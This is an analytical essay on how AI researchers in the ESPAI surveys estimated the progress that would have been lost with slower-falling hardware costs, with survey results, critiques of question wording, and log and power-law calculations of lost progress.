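# Expert judgement about what drives AI progress: estimating the contribution of a single input such as cheaper hardware

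## What it means to ask how much one input contributed

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on researchers, computers, training data, new methods and funding. These have grown together, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers about this in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

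AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told respondents that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years, then asked how much less progress in AI they would have expected if it had fallen by a factor of only 5. Their answers estimate the *lost progress*, the percentage by which progress over a period would have been smaller if one input had been lower. The median answer was 50%.

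It is unclear what a right answer would look like, partly because progress in AI has no agreed unit. If an image classifier's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, one person will say that it has halved its errors and another that it has gained five percentage points. AI Impacts told respondents to think of progress "as you naturally conceive of it", which acknowledges the difficulty but leaves each of them to resolve it alone. Respondents also need a view on how progress depends on computing. Someone who thinks that progress rises in proportion to the computation a dollar buys should answer 75%, while someone who thinks that every doubling adds the same amount should answer a little under half. They also have to guess what researchers would have done if chips had been more expensive, because nobody observed that. Researchers might have spent more, or looked harder for methods that needed less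 computation.

### The inputs and how they connect

An *input* is anything on which AI progress depends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three: computing, algorithms and data. According to the report, the computing used in the largest training runs, the long computations that produce models, grows by a factor of about 5 each year, and training datasets grow by a factor of about 2.5. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Researchers and money contribute indirectly. Money buys chips and pays salaries, and researchers find the algorithms and prepare the data. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

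Cheaper chips make a larger training run affordable, but most spending on research computing goes to other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final runs behind their released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins and cover only three companies. Still, final runs took a minority of the spending at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

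Cheaper chips also let researchers run more experiments, which is how they find better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computation behind 36 innovations used by the developers of two prominent open models, based on the paper that introduced each innovation. Some needed very little computation. Among those that needed a measurable amount, the requirement grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

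Economists have started to map these connections. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers, experiments and existing AI systems together produce better algorithms. Algorithms, data and training computation then produce more capable systems, which earn money that buys more chips and data. If hardware prices had fallen less, several of these links would be weaker, including some that lead to better algorithms. A respondent who considers only how cheaper hardware allows bigger training runs is therefore answering a narrower question than one who counts all its effects.

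### Price-performance and the log scale

*Price-performance* is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI training runs. When price-performance rises by a factor of 20, a job that used to cost $20 costs $1.

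In the imagined world, where the price falls by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a dollar buys only a quarter as much as in the real one. The difference looks much smaller when the same falls are written as price cuts of 80% and 95%.

A third description uses doublings. On a *log scale*, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 are evenly spaced, one doubling apart. The number 5 is just past 4, at 2.3 doublings from 1, and 20 is just past 16, at 4.3 doublings. On this scale, a fall by a factor of 5 is therefore 54% of the way to a fall by a factor of 20, which is why the survey question describes it as "around half as far on a log scale".

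Researchers who study hardware prefer this scale because chips tend to improve by multiplication. Over ten years, a factor of 20 means that price-performance doubles every 2.3 years, and a factor of 5 means that it doubles every 4.3 years. The real rate has moved around. An older analysis of GPUs by Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years, close to the survey's premise. For chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI put the gain at about 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, which would compound to a factor of more than 50 over a decade. That growth came in spurts. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. (The calculation uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and real workloads can fall well short of those.)

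The amount of computing that researchers use depends on their budgets as well as on price-performance. Barnett notes that the computation behind new algorithms grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while price-performance, on the estimate he used, grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so cheaper chips cannot account for all of the growth. Because cheaper hardware is only one cause of the growth in computing, an estimate of how much computing contributed to AI progress is not an estimate of how much cheaper hardware contributed.

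### Share, lost progress and the gain from a little more

"How much did hardware contribute?" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them. A small invented example shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose a laboratory keeps the same budget for ten years. Over that time, the computation a dollar buys grows 16-fold, and better algorithms let the same computation achieve 16 times as much. The laboratory's *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, therefore grows 256-fold. That is eight doublings, four from hardware and four from algorithms, so by this count hardware contributed 50% of past progress.

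If price-performance grew only 4-fold, the laboratory would finish with 64 times its original effective compute instead of 256 times. Lost progress would be 75% if progress means effective compute itself, and 25% if it means the number of doublings, which would fall from eight to six. Both figures differ from the 50% share.

A manager deciding today whether to buy more chips needs another number, the effect of adding a little computing while everything else stays fixed. Economists call this an elasticity, and Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. In the example, 1% more computation gives 1% more effective compute, and this would be true even if hardware had not improved in the previous ten years. An elasticity can also shrink. If a laboratory has plenty of chips but too few good ideas to test on them, one more chip adds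 little, however much chips mattered in the past.

Dividing progress into shares is difficult when one input helps to produce another, because it is unclear which should get the credit. In a typical calculation, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measures how much AI models sped up professional work over calendar time, estimates how much of the gain came from greater training computation, and assigns the remainder to algorithmic progress. That remainder also includes software improvements and users' growing skill. The estimate for computation was too imprecise to distinguish from zero by the usual statistical standard, so the split is rough. But even an exact split would credit algorithmic progress alone for an algorithm that researchers found by running thousands of cheap experiments. If chips had been more expensive, some of those experiments would not have happened. That loss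 counts in an estimate of how much progress would be lost without cheaper hardware, so that estimate can be large even when hardware's share is modest.

### Why ask people at all

Nobody can rerun the decade with more expensive chips, but experiments can answer part of the question. Some developers release families of models that differ in size but share the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used two such families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to see how performance varies with training computation when the algorithms stay the same. They measured performance by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. They inferred some of the horizons from other benchmarks. With both quantities on log scales, the points fell close to a straight line over about four orders of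 magnitude of computation, with some levelling off at the top. This is useful evidence about how computation affects performance when algorithms are fixed, but it cannot show which algorithms researchers would have failed to find with fewer chips.

The historical record doesn't help much with that either, because the inputs rose together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes that earlier estimates measured algorithmic progress over time, during a period when the computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore result from growing budgets. Companies also keep many of the relevant figures private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research spending laboratories devote to running AI models as research assistants, and they describe estimates of training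 computation since 2024 as uncertain.

Researchers inside the field are worth asking because they have seen some of what is missing from the public record, such as failed experiments and projects delayed by a lack of chips. Better measurement would not remove the need for judgement. METR (2025), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran a pilot survey of 8 forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction), partly because experts still disagreed about what existing measurements of AI's research ability implied.

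Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, gave an early warning about relying on such judgements. He observed that people on different sides of debates about AI were using different implicit models of what drives progress, and rarely spelled them out in enough detail for anyone to test the assumptions or extrapolate from them. He called for explicit models with hardware as a separate variable, and described four ways in which hardware and software interact. Faster hardware lets a given algorithm perform better. Better software lets researchers use more hardware at once by splitting the work across many machines. Either one can make the same task run faster. Faster hardware also lets researchers try more ideas in a given time, which speeds up the search for algorithms. He also wanted the models to include human effort, with funding as one possible measure, and the availability of training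 data. AI Impacts asked about nearly the same inputs a year later.

The hardware question can be read as a request to run a model of this kind in one's head and report only the output. Two respondents who both write 50% may have reached that figure by different causal paths. Brundage also reported, from earlier work on AI predictions, that forecasts built on models had generally done better than those built on intuition, which counts somewhat against the exercise. Explicit models now exist. One from Epoch AI projects algorithms, investment, and the availability and cost of computing separately, so a user can change one projection and see how the forecast changes. But somebody still has to choose the numbers that go into it, and where measurements are lacking, that choice again relies on judgement.

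### What the answers are for

Forecasters want these estimates because hardware may not keep getting cheaper at the old pace. The year after the first survey, Grace, who leads AI Impacts, wrote that price-performance tentatively seemed to be improving more slowly than usual (Grace 2017). If improvement did slow, a forecaster would need to know how much to lower their forecast of AI progress.

Whitfill and colleagues give an example of such a subtraction. In their model, halving the growth rate of research computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows towards the end of the decade, the forecast date for a one-month time horizon moved from 2029 to 2033. The result depends on the assumption, which they acknowledge is contestable, that computing for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress.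 They also assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the slowdown in their forecast comes from spending. To estimate the effect of slower hardware improvement, a forecaster would change the price-performance trend instead, and would have to judge whether laboratories would spend more to compensate.

The other main use is judging policies that restrict computing, such as export controls on chips or legal limits on the size of training runs. These policies deliberately create something like the world the survey imagines. Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations he studied under even a strict cap on computing, such as eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

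I would not put much weight on the count as a measure of lost progress, because it treats a minor refinement and a major breakthrough as one innovation each.

Barnett lists weighing innovations by their value as work still to do. His figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true amount of computing used was higher, although researchers under a cap would probably have learned to use less. Those who favour strict limits also take algorithms into account. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict algorithm research as well as computing, and would let its governing body adjust the computing thresholds as methods improve.

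## The survey questions and what researchers answered

The hardware question is one of five, each about a different input. AI Impacts introduced them as questions about "the sensitivity of progress in AI capabilities to changes in inputs". Each asks respondents to imagine a past with less of one input and estimate what percentage of progress would have been lost. AI Impacts kept the wording almost unchanged when it repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, so there are three sets of answers.

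### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew its sample from people who had published at either conference in 2021. AI Impacts randomly split this group with another team running its own survey, and contacted about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 (17%) responded, and 536 of them finished the survey.

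The third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was much larger. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited authors from six venues instead of two and offered each participant $50. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

With response rates this low, differences between the people who responded and those who did not could affect the results. In the journal version of the same paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who responded to the 2023 survey with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This is a drawback for the hardware question, because companies pay for the largest training runs and their staff see most directly what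 cheaper chips make possible. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond.

The survey team found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. However, they used forecasts about human-level AI and its consequences to test whether these differences between people went with differences of opinion. A group of researchers could hold typical views about when AI will match humans and still disagree with their colleagues about how much computing has contributed to progress.

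Many respondents had also seen only part of the period they were judging. The questions about inputs mostly concern the past decade, but among those who answered a separate question about their careers in 2023, the median person had worked in their main research area for five years. Someone with five years' experience may know the earlier history well from reading and from colleagues, but would not remember which projects a shortage of chips delayed.

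### How AI Impacts divided up the questions

The survey was short (an estimated median of 12 minutes in 2016), so each person received only a random selection of the questions. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the block on inputs is labelled "4 of 7", as are two other blocks, one about progress in the respondent's own research area and one about disagreements among researchers. Each person seems to have received one of the three. Those who received the block on inputs answered three of its five questions, chosen at random.

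This left small groups. The five questions received 333 answers in total, which implies about 111 people if everyone answered all three of their questions. About three in ten of those people, or 33, would have received any particular pair of questions, such as hardware and algorithms. A comparison between two inputs in 2016 is therefore mostly a comparison between different people. Random allocation makes the comparison fair on average, but with groups of 60 or 70, one group can easily contain, by chance, more people who think their input is important.

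According to the printout, AI Impacts also gave about a tenth of respondents an optional comment box asking how they had interpreted the questions, and gave another tenth a box asking which considerations had been important. For the questions on inputs, each box would have gone to roughly 11 people.

Some of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 had taken part in 2016, or in a follow-up survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. AI Impacts gave them the same questions as before so that it could compare each person's answers over time. That comparison would be the best way to find out whether individuals had changed their minds about hardware, but the medians that AI Impacts published for the inputs do not separate these people from the other respondents.

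### The five questions

AI Impacts let respondents choose their own measure of progress and told them that it was "looking for approximate answers". Each question describes a different hypothetical past, then asks how much less progress the respondent would expect to have seen.

Respondents imagine that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the past decade, for example that a field had 500 researchers instead of 1,000, "of the same quality". That phrase rules out keeping the loss small by assuming that the 500 missing researchers were the least productive ones.

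In the **computing cost** question, which covers hardware, the cost of computing falls by a factor of 5 instead of 20. This is the only one of the five questions that includes a historical fact and has respondents imagine it were different. The others give no figures for the number of researchers or for laboratory spending, apart from round numbers used as illustrations.

**Training data.** Here the effort put into increasing "the size and availability of training datasets" is cut in half. The question lets respondents choose between two possible results: there might be half as many datasets, or the existing ones might be "substantially smaller or lower quality". It is hard to say how much data this leaves, because halving the effort would not necessarily halve the data.

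In the funding scenario, AI research has half as much money in both universities and companies. For example, an average laboratory has a budget of $10 million a year instead of $20 million.

**Algorithms.** Respondents are asked to imagine half as much progress in AI algorithms, for instance with "conceptual insights being half as frequent". Unlike the first question, which reduces the effort researchers put in, this one reduces what they discover.

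The questions also differ in how much help respondents get with the arithmetic. For researcher effort, AI Impacts told respondents to write 50 if they thought progress was "linear in the number of researchers", and 20 if they thought only 20% less progress would have been made. For hardware, it told them to write 75 if they thought progress was linear in 1/cost (that is, in price-performance), and showed the calculation, 1 − 5/20 = 75%. The second example was again 20.

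The other three questions give only one example answer, 20, although AI Impacts could have added that halving funding would halve progress if progress were linear in funding. So 20 appears as a possible answer in all five questions, and a second, higher number appears in two. The second number is much higher for hardware than for researchers because the imagined cut is deeper, leaving a quarter of the computation per dollar, compared with half of the researchers.

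### What they answered

The table gives the median lost progress for each input in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results as a chart instead of a list of numbers, so the last column shows only how the inputs ranked. They have also released the anonymised data.

| Input | Median in 2016 (number of answers) | Median in 2022 | Effect on progress in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% (71) | 25% | One of the two smallest |
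| Computing cost | 50% (64) | 60% | Largest |
| Training data | 40% (71) | 50% | In between |
| Funding | 40% (68) | 35% | In between |
| Algorithms | 50% (59) | 50% | One of the two smallest |

In all three surveys, computing cost ranked first, although it tied with algorithms in 2016, and researcher effort ranked at or near the bottom. The gap between them was 20 percentage points in 2016 and 35 points in 2022, when the median for computing cost was more than double the median for researcher effort.

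Both medians are also below the answers that AI Impacts gave for a linear relationship. The typical respondent thought that halving the number of researchers would reduce progress by a quarter to a third, and that cutting computation per dollar by three-quarters would reduce it by 50% or 60%. Most respondents seem to have believed in diminishing returns to both inputs, if they took the questions as intended.

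The ranking of algorithms is less settled. In both 2016 and 2022, the typical answer was that half as much algorithmic progress would mean half as much progress overall. By 2023, algorithms had dropped to the bottom of the ranking, alongside researcher effort.

The reason for the change is unclear. The 2022 and 2023 surveys covered almost the same decade, so events in that period can explain little of it. Respondents may have seen the decade differently after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Their combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers also moved, from 2060 to 2047.

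The sample had changed too. The four venues added in 2023 brought in researchers from a wider range of specialties, some of which may depend less than others on new algorithms or on computing. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the old and new venues and found similar opinions, but their published comparison covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not the questions on inputs.

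Chance could also account for some of the movement. If the 64 answers to the 2016 hardware question are ranked from lowest to highest, the usual 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 24th answer to the 41st. Those two answers can be far apart if opinions vary widely. The rise in the hardware median from 50% to 60% is therefore weak evidence that researchers came to think hardware more important, and the five-point changes for researcher effort and funding are weaker evidence still. AI Impacts did not list the number of answers to each question in 2022, which makes the comparison harder to assess.

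Even if the median really rose, researchers may not have changed their minds, because the two surveys covered different decades. The past decade began in 2006 for the 2016 survey and in 2012 for the 2022 survey, so the two periods share only about four years. The median could have risen because researchers had thought all along that cheap computing mattered more in the second period than in the first.

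Opinions varied a great deal in every survey. Grace and colleagues reported "a wide range of views about each input" in 2023, and took this to imply a lot of uncertainty. The range measures disagreement between respondents, which is a little different, because each person gave a single number without saying how sure they were. A researcher who thought carefully about chip prices and settled on 20% looks the same in the data as one who had no idea and copied the example. If most respondents were guessing, the true uncertainty could be larger than the spread of their answers, because people who guess often choose the same round numbers.

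### From ten years to "n years"

In 2016, the hardware question began "Over the last 10 years the cost of computing hardware has fallen". In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts changed "10 years" to "n years" and did not say what n was. The other four questions still referred to the past decade.

The 2023 question kept the phrase "over the last n years" from 2022, which suggests that the "n" was not a placeholder somebody forgot to fill in. Grace and colleagues note the phrase and explain that they worded this question differently from the other four "to match previous surveys". It matches the 2022 survey, but it matches the 2016 survey only in the size of the two price falls, not in the period.

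AI Impacts may have removed the ten years on purpose, because a fall by a factor of 20 might not have occurred in the ten years before 2022. If the period is left open, the claim is true for some value of n, and the factors of 20 and 5 can stay the same from one survey to the next. However, respondents then have to supply the period themselves or answer without one.

Respondents' estimates of n could easily differ by several years. Price-performance takes seven and a half years to rise by a factor of 20 at Epoch AI's recent rate of 49% a year, and more than eleven at the roughly 30% that Barnett used. Respondents who knew neither figure may not have noticed the n. If they did, they probably assumed ten years, as in the neighbouring questions.

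Whether this affects the answer depends on the respondent's method. Someone who applies a simple rule, such as proportional progress or equal gains from every doubling, does not need to know n, because either rule uses only the factors of 5 and 20. The answer is the same whether the fall in cost took seven years or eleven.

A respondent who thinks through the history, rather than applying a formula, might ask which systems researchers could have afforded to train and which they would have had to postpone. They need to know when the period starts, because their answer depends on which systems fall within it. Their judgement is arguably the most useful, because it draws on knowledge of the field that a formula leaves out.

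The change also makes the results a little harder to compare. The hardware median rose by ten points from 2016 to 2022, but some of the rise could come from the question's new wording. Within the later surveys, a respondent might be comparing the effect of fewer researchers over ten years with that of more expensive chips over eight. Grace and colleagues nevertheless put all five results in one chart, under a title about halving inputs "over the past decade", and mentioned the exception in a footnote. In the journal version, they moved the explanation into the chart's caption.

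I doubt that the missing number did much harm. Most respondents were giving quick estimates in a survey of about 15 minutes, and they could infer a sensible default from the neighbouring questions. But the problem would have been easy to avoid, either by choosing a period in which costs did fall by a factor of 20 or by changing the factor to match the decade.

### How the authors read the results

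In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues concluded from the chart that respondents saw all five inputs as having contributed substantially to AI progress. They also noted that the answers were fairly evenly distributed across the inputs, and argued that this counts against a common story in which cheap computing is the "dominant driver" of progress.

If researchers believed that cheap computing had caused most AI progress, they should have expected a much greater loss of progress from expensive hardware than from a shortage of any other input. They did expect the greatest loss from expensive hardware, but not by a large enough margin to single it out as the main cause. On this reading, researchers credit several inputs, with computing slightly ahead.

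The earlier results fit this description to different degrees. In 2016, algorithms matched computing, and data and funding were only ten points lower. The 2022 medians are more spread out, and someone who saw only those might have put more emphasis on the gap between computing and researcher effort.

The journal version is more cautious. Grace and colleagues moved the results on inputs from the main text to an appendix and left out the sentence about cheap computing. They kept the finding that a smaller fall in computing costs would have had the greatest effect, but no longer named researcher effort and algorithms as the inputs with the least effect. They may have been saving space, since they moved many other results to the appendix too. Still, anyone who cites the survey as evidence against the importance of cheap computing is relying on an interpretation that appears in the preprint but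 not in the published article.

That interpretation also assumes that answers about five different cuts can be compared, and that respondents understood the questions. The authors had some doubts about whether respondents understood, because both versions drew many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. They did not exclude any answers to these questions in 2023, so the extreme ones remain in the results.

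## How a change in hardware cost becomes a percentage of progress lost

To convert price falls by factors of 20 and 5 into a percentage of progress lost, a respondent needs a rule relating progress to computation per dollar. Plausible rules give answers from under 50% to almost 80%, so the medians of 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 are hard to interpret without knowing which rules could have produced them.

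Except for the 75% that AI Impacts gave as an example, the percentages derived here from the two factors are this report's own calculations, not survey results. Nobody knows how many respondents made similar calculations. The calculations assume that laboratories spend the same amount in both worlds, so the computation they use rises in proportion to price-performance. At first, they also assume that hardware is the only input that changes.

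### Progress in proportion to computation per dollar

Under the *linear-in-1/cost assumption*, progress is proportional to computation per dollar. AI Impacts compares the levels that the field reaches in the two worlds and calculates a loss of 1 − 5/20 = 75%.

The question, however, is about progress made during the period, which excludes what the field already had at the start. If a dollar bought 1 unit of computation at the start, it bought 20 at the end, a gain of 19. In the imagined world it buys 5 at the end, a gain of 4. Lost progress is therefore 1 − 4/19, or 79%.

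Gains are the better comparison because they give the right answer when the cost of computing does not fall at all. If hardware is the only source of progress, there would then have been no progress, and the loss should be 100%. Comparing gains gives 100%, but comparing levels gives 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

Comparing levels by their ratio also requires a true zero, which many measures of AI lack. Chess ratings, for example, have no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change who beats whom, but it would change the ratio between any two different ratings. The ratio between two gains would stay the same.

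Under the linear rule, the two methods differ by only four points, so the simplification seems reasonable for AI Impacts' quick illustration. The gap is much larger with diminishing returns.

### Equal progress from every doubling

Under the *logarithmic assumption*, each doubling of computation per dollar adds the same amount of progress. The imagined world has two fewer doublings than the real world's 4.32, so it loses 46% of the progress. The share lost is 1 − ln 5/ln 20, where ln is the natural logarithm (any other base gives the same result).

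So a field that can afford only a quarter as much computation still makes more than half of the progress. The two missing doublings account for 15 of the 20 units of computation that a dollar buys at the end of the real decade, but under this rule they add only as much progress as any other two doublings.

### The power law in between

Both rules belong to a larger family. In a power law, progress is proportional to computation per dollar raised to some exponent, *a*. An exponent of 1 is the linear rule. With an exponent of 0.5, progress follows the square root, so doubling it takes four times the computation. The general formula is

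lost progress = 1 − (5^a − 1)/(20^a − 1)

The two subtractions of 1 remove the starting level, as they did in 4/19. When *a* is 0, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined, but as *a* shrinks towards 0, the result approaches the logarithmic 46%. This happens because a number raised to a small power *a* is close to 1 plus *a* times its logarithm, so *a* cancels out once the 1s are subtracted. A power law with a small exponent is therefore almost the same as a logarithmic relation.

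| Exponent *a* | Lost progress, comparing gains | Lost progress, comparing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 46% | Near 0% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 24% |
| 0.37 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 75% |

If respondents compared gains, the ten-point rise in the median between 2016 and 2022 implies a nearly fourfold rise in the exponent, from 0.1 to about 0.37. If they followed the survey's example and compared levels, the exponent rises only from 0.5 to about 0.66. An answer of 50%, the 2016 median, could therefore come from someone who thinks the relation is nearly logarithmic or from someone who thinks it follows a square root.

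Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled AI research as the product of computing, labour and a general productivity term, with an exponent of 0.20 on computing, which falls inside this range. In standard economic theory, the exponent on capital equals capital's share of an industry's output. They estimated that share from what American research and development organisations spend on pay, rather than fitting the exponent to AI data.

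If only hardware changes, a value of 0.20 gives a loss of 54%. The loss is smaller when the other inputs in the model grow too. For a measure that doubles every ten years, as papers and patents roughly did, the loss is 48%. For the machine learning benchmarks, which doubled every two and a half to three years, it is just over a quarter. The faster a measure grows overall, the less the starting level matters, and the closer the loss is to the figure in the table's last column.

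### A ceiling of 46%

Suppose that progress is logarithmic in computation per dollar and that the other inputs add their own contributions. Slower hardware improvement then removes 46% of the progress that came from hardware and does not affect the rest. The fraction of all progress lost is therefore 46% times hardware's share. The loss is 23% if hardware accounted for half of all progress, and reaches its maximum of 46% if hardware accounted for all of it.

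Counting hardware's indirect effects does not raise this ceiling. A respondent might credit hardware with the algorithms that cheap experiments made possible. That increases hardware's share, but the share still cannot exceed 100%. (This assumes that the indirect benefits also come in equal steps with each doubling.)

Both survey medians are above the 46% ceiling. The 2016 median is only slightly above it, and a respondent who calculated 46% might well have rounded it to 50%, particularly as the question describes the smaller fall as "around half as far". But 46% is right only if hardware was responsible for all progress, and the same survey's median for algorithms was as high as its median for hardware. The 2022 median is harder to reconcile with these assumptions, since it would require hardware to have contributed 130% of progress.

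There are several possible explanations. Respondents may believe the relation is steeper than linear. Under the linear rule, the loss can be at most 79%, and it reaches 60% only if hardware contributed about three-quarters of progress. Respondents may think of the inputs as complements, so that expensive computing would also have made researchers less productive. Or the 75% in the worked example may have pulled their answers upwards (anchoring). The medians are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and all could be partly true.

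Low answers are easier to explain. A respondent should answer 20%, the survey's other example, if they think progress is logarithmic, inputs contribute additively, and hardware contributed 43% of progress.

### Why so many measures follow the logarithm

Chess programs are an example of how a logarithmic relation can arise. A traditional program searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the resulting positions. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means evaluating a million. Each extra move multiplies the work by ten, so search depth grows only with the logarithm of the computation.

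Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used this example and looked for the same pattern in five fields. They collected records of performance and computing power, some going back to the 1950s, and estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing | Variation in performance explained by computing | Data points |
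|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error lower by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. The estimate for chess is that a 20-fold increase in computing adds 315 Elo points and a 5-fold increase adds 169. The difference of 146 points is 46% of the larger gain, as follows from the logarithmic rule.

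Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing must grow exponentially to produce steady improvement. They contrast this with economic theory, which usually assumes a power law. They also fitted power laws and found very small exponents, between 0.02 and 0.11 in size. With exponents that small, between 45% and 50% of progress would be lost, so in these fields the answer to the survey question hardly depends on which form is correct.

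The evidence is stronger for some fields than for others. Only five of the roughly 200 protein folding papers the researchers reviewed contained enough information to estimate the computing used. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable. For the remaining company, BP, they removed the time trend from the results because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easier sites. Chess and weather forecasting have more data and a close fit. Go has the most data, but computing explains only about half of the variation.

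All five analyses also rely on historical records, in which better algorithms arrived alongside faster machines. Thompson and colleagues cite engineering tests as evidence that computing caused the improvement. For example, the American weather agency can run a forecast for twice as long as usual to see what a machine twice as fast would achieve. These tests support the claim that computing helps, but they don't show how much of the long-run trend it caused. Thompson and colleagues also credit computing with the algorithm changes needed to make use of it.

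For language models, the main evidence comes from *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's error at predicting text falls as developers use more computation to train it. The error follows a power law with a small negative exponent. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain how this carries over to answering questions. A correct answer requires the model to get a series of words right, so when errors are rare, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly the error per word multiplied by the number of words. Each halving of the rate of wrong answers therefore requires halving the error per word, which takes about 90 times as much computation under a widely used scaling law.

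By that estimate, 20 times the computation would cut the rate of wrong answers by 37%, and 5 times would cut it by 22%. Having 5 times instead of 20 would therefore lose 41% of the progress if progress means the reduction in wrong answers, and 46% if it means the number of times the error rate halves. The two percentages are close because the exponent is small, as in chess and weather forecasting. The derivation treats each word as an independent risk and ignores the part of the prediction error that no amount of computation can remove, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

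Some researchers build the logarithm into their models from the start. In one calculation, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) represents a model's general capability as a multiple of the logarithm of its training computation plus a fixed amount for each year that passes. The 46% ceiling comes from this same combination of a logarithmic effect of computing and an added contribution from everything else. The paper warns that algorithms and computing grew together, so the calculation is less an independent test of the logarithmic form than evidence that specialists find it useful.

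### Saturated tests and thresholds

A test score can't keep rising like a logarithm because it stops at 100%, so scores on many tests follow an S-shaped curve as computation grows. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes this pattern for MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, with slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then slow progress again as scores approach the top. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI systems working on long tasks. In eight of ten task categories, an S-shaped curve fitted the relationship between scores and the logarithm of working time better than a straight line did.

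On such a curve, the share of progress lost depends on where the field started. Suppose the odds of a correct answer on a hypothetical test are proportional to computation per dollar, and hardware improved 20-fold in the real world but only 5-fold in the imagined one. Models that started with a score of 1% would reach 17% in the real world and 5% in the imagined one, so 76% of the progress would be lost. If they started at 50%, they would reach 95% and 83%, and the loss would be 26%. The slower improvement lowers the final score by about 12 points in both cases, but the total real-world gain is only 16 points from the lower start, compared with 45 from the higher one.

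The percentage of progress lost can also depend on the length of the period. Over twenty years at the same annual rates, the two factors would be 400 and 25 instead of 20 and 5. Lost progress would still be 46% under the logarithmic assumption, but it would rise to 94% under the linear rule. On the test that began at 50%, it would fall to 7%, because scores would be close to the maximum even in the slower world. Fogelson and colleagues prove more generally that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between a developer whose computing grows quickly and one whose computing grows more slowly eventually disappears. They also prove that if the measure has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation).

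Thresholds cause a different problem, because progress that is gradual on one measure can look sudden on another. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 80%, it completes the task about one time in nine. Someone who judges progress by completed tasks would conclude that almost all the progress came at the end, and that a shortage of computing would have prevented most of it.

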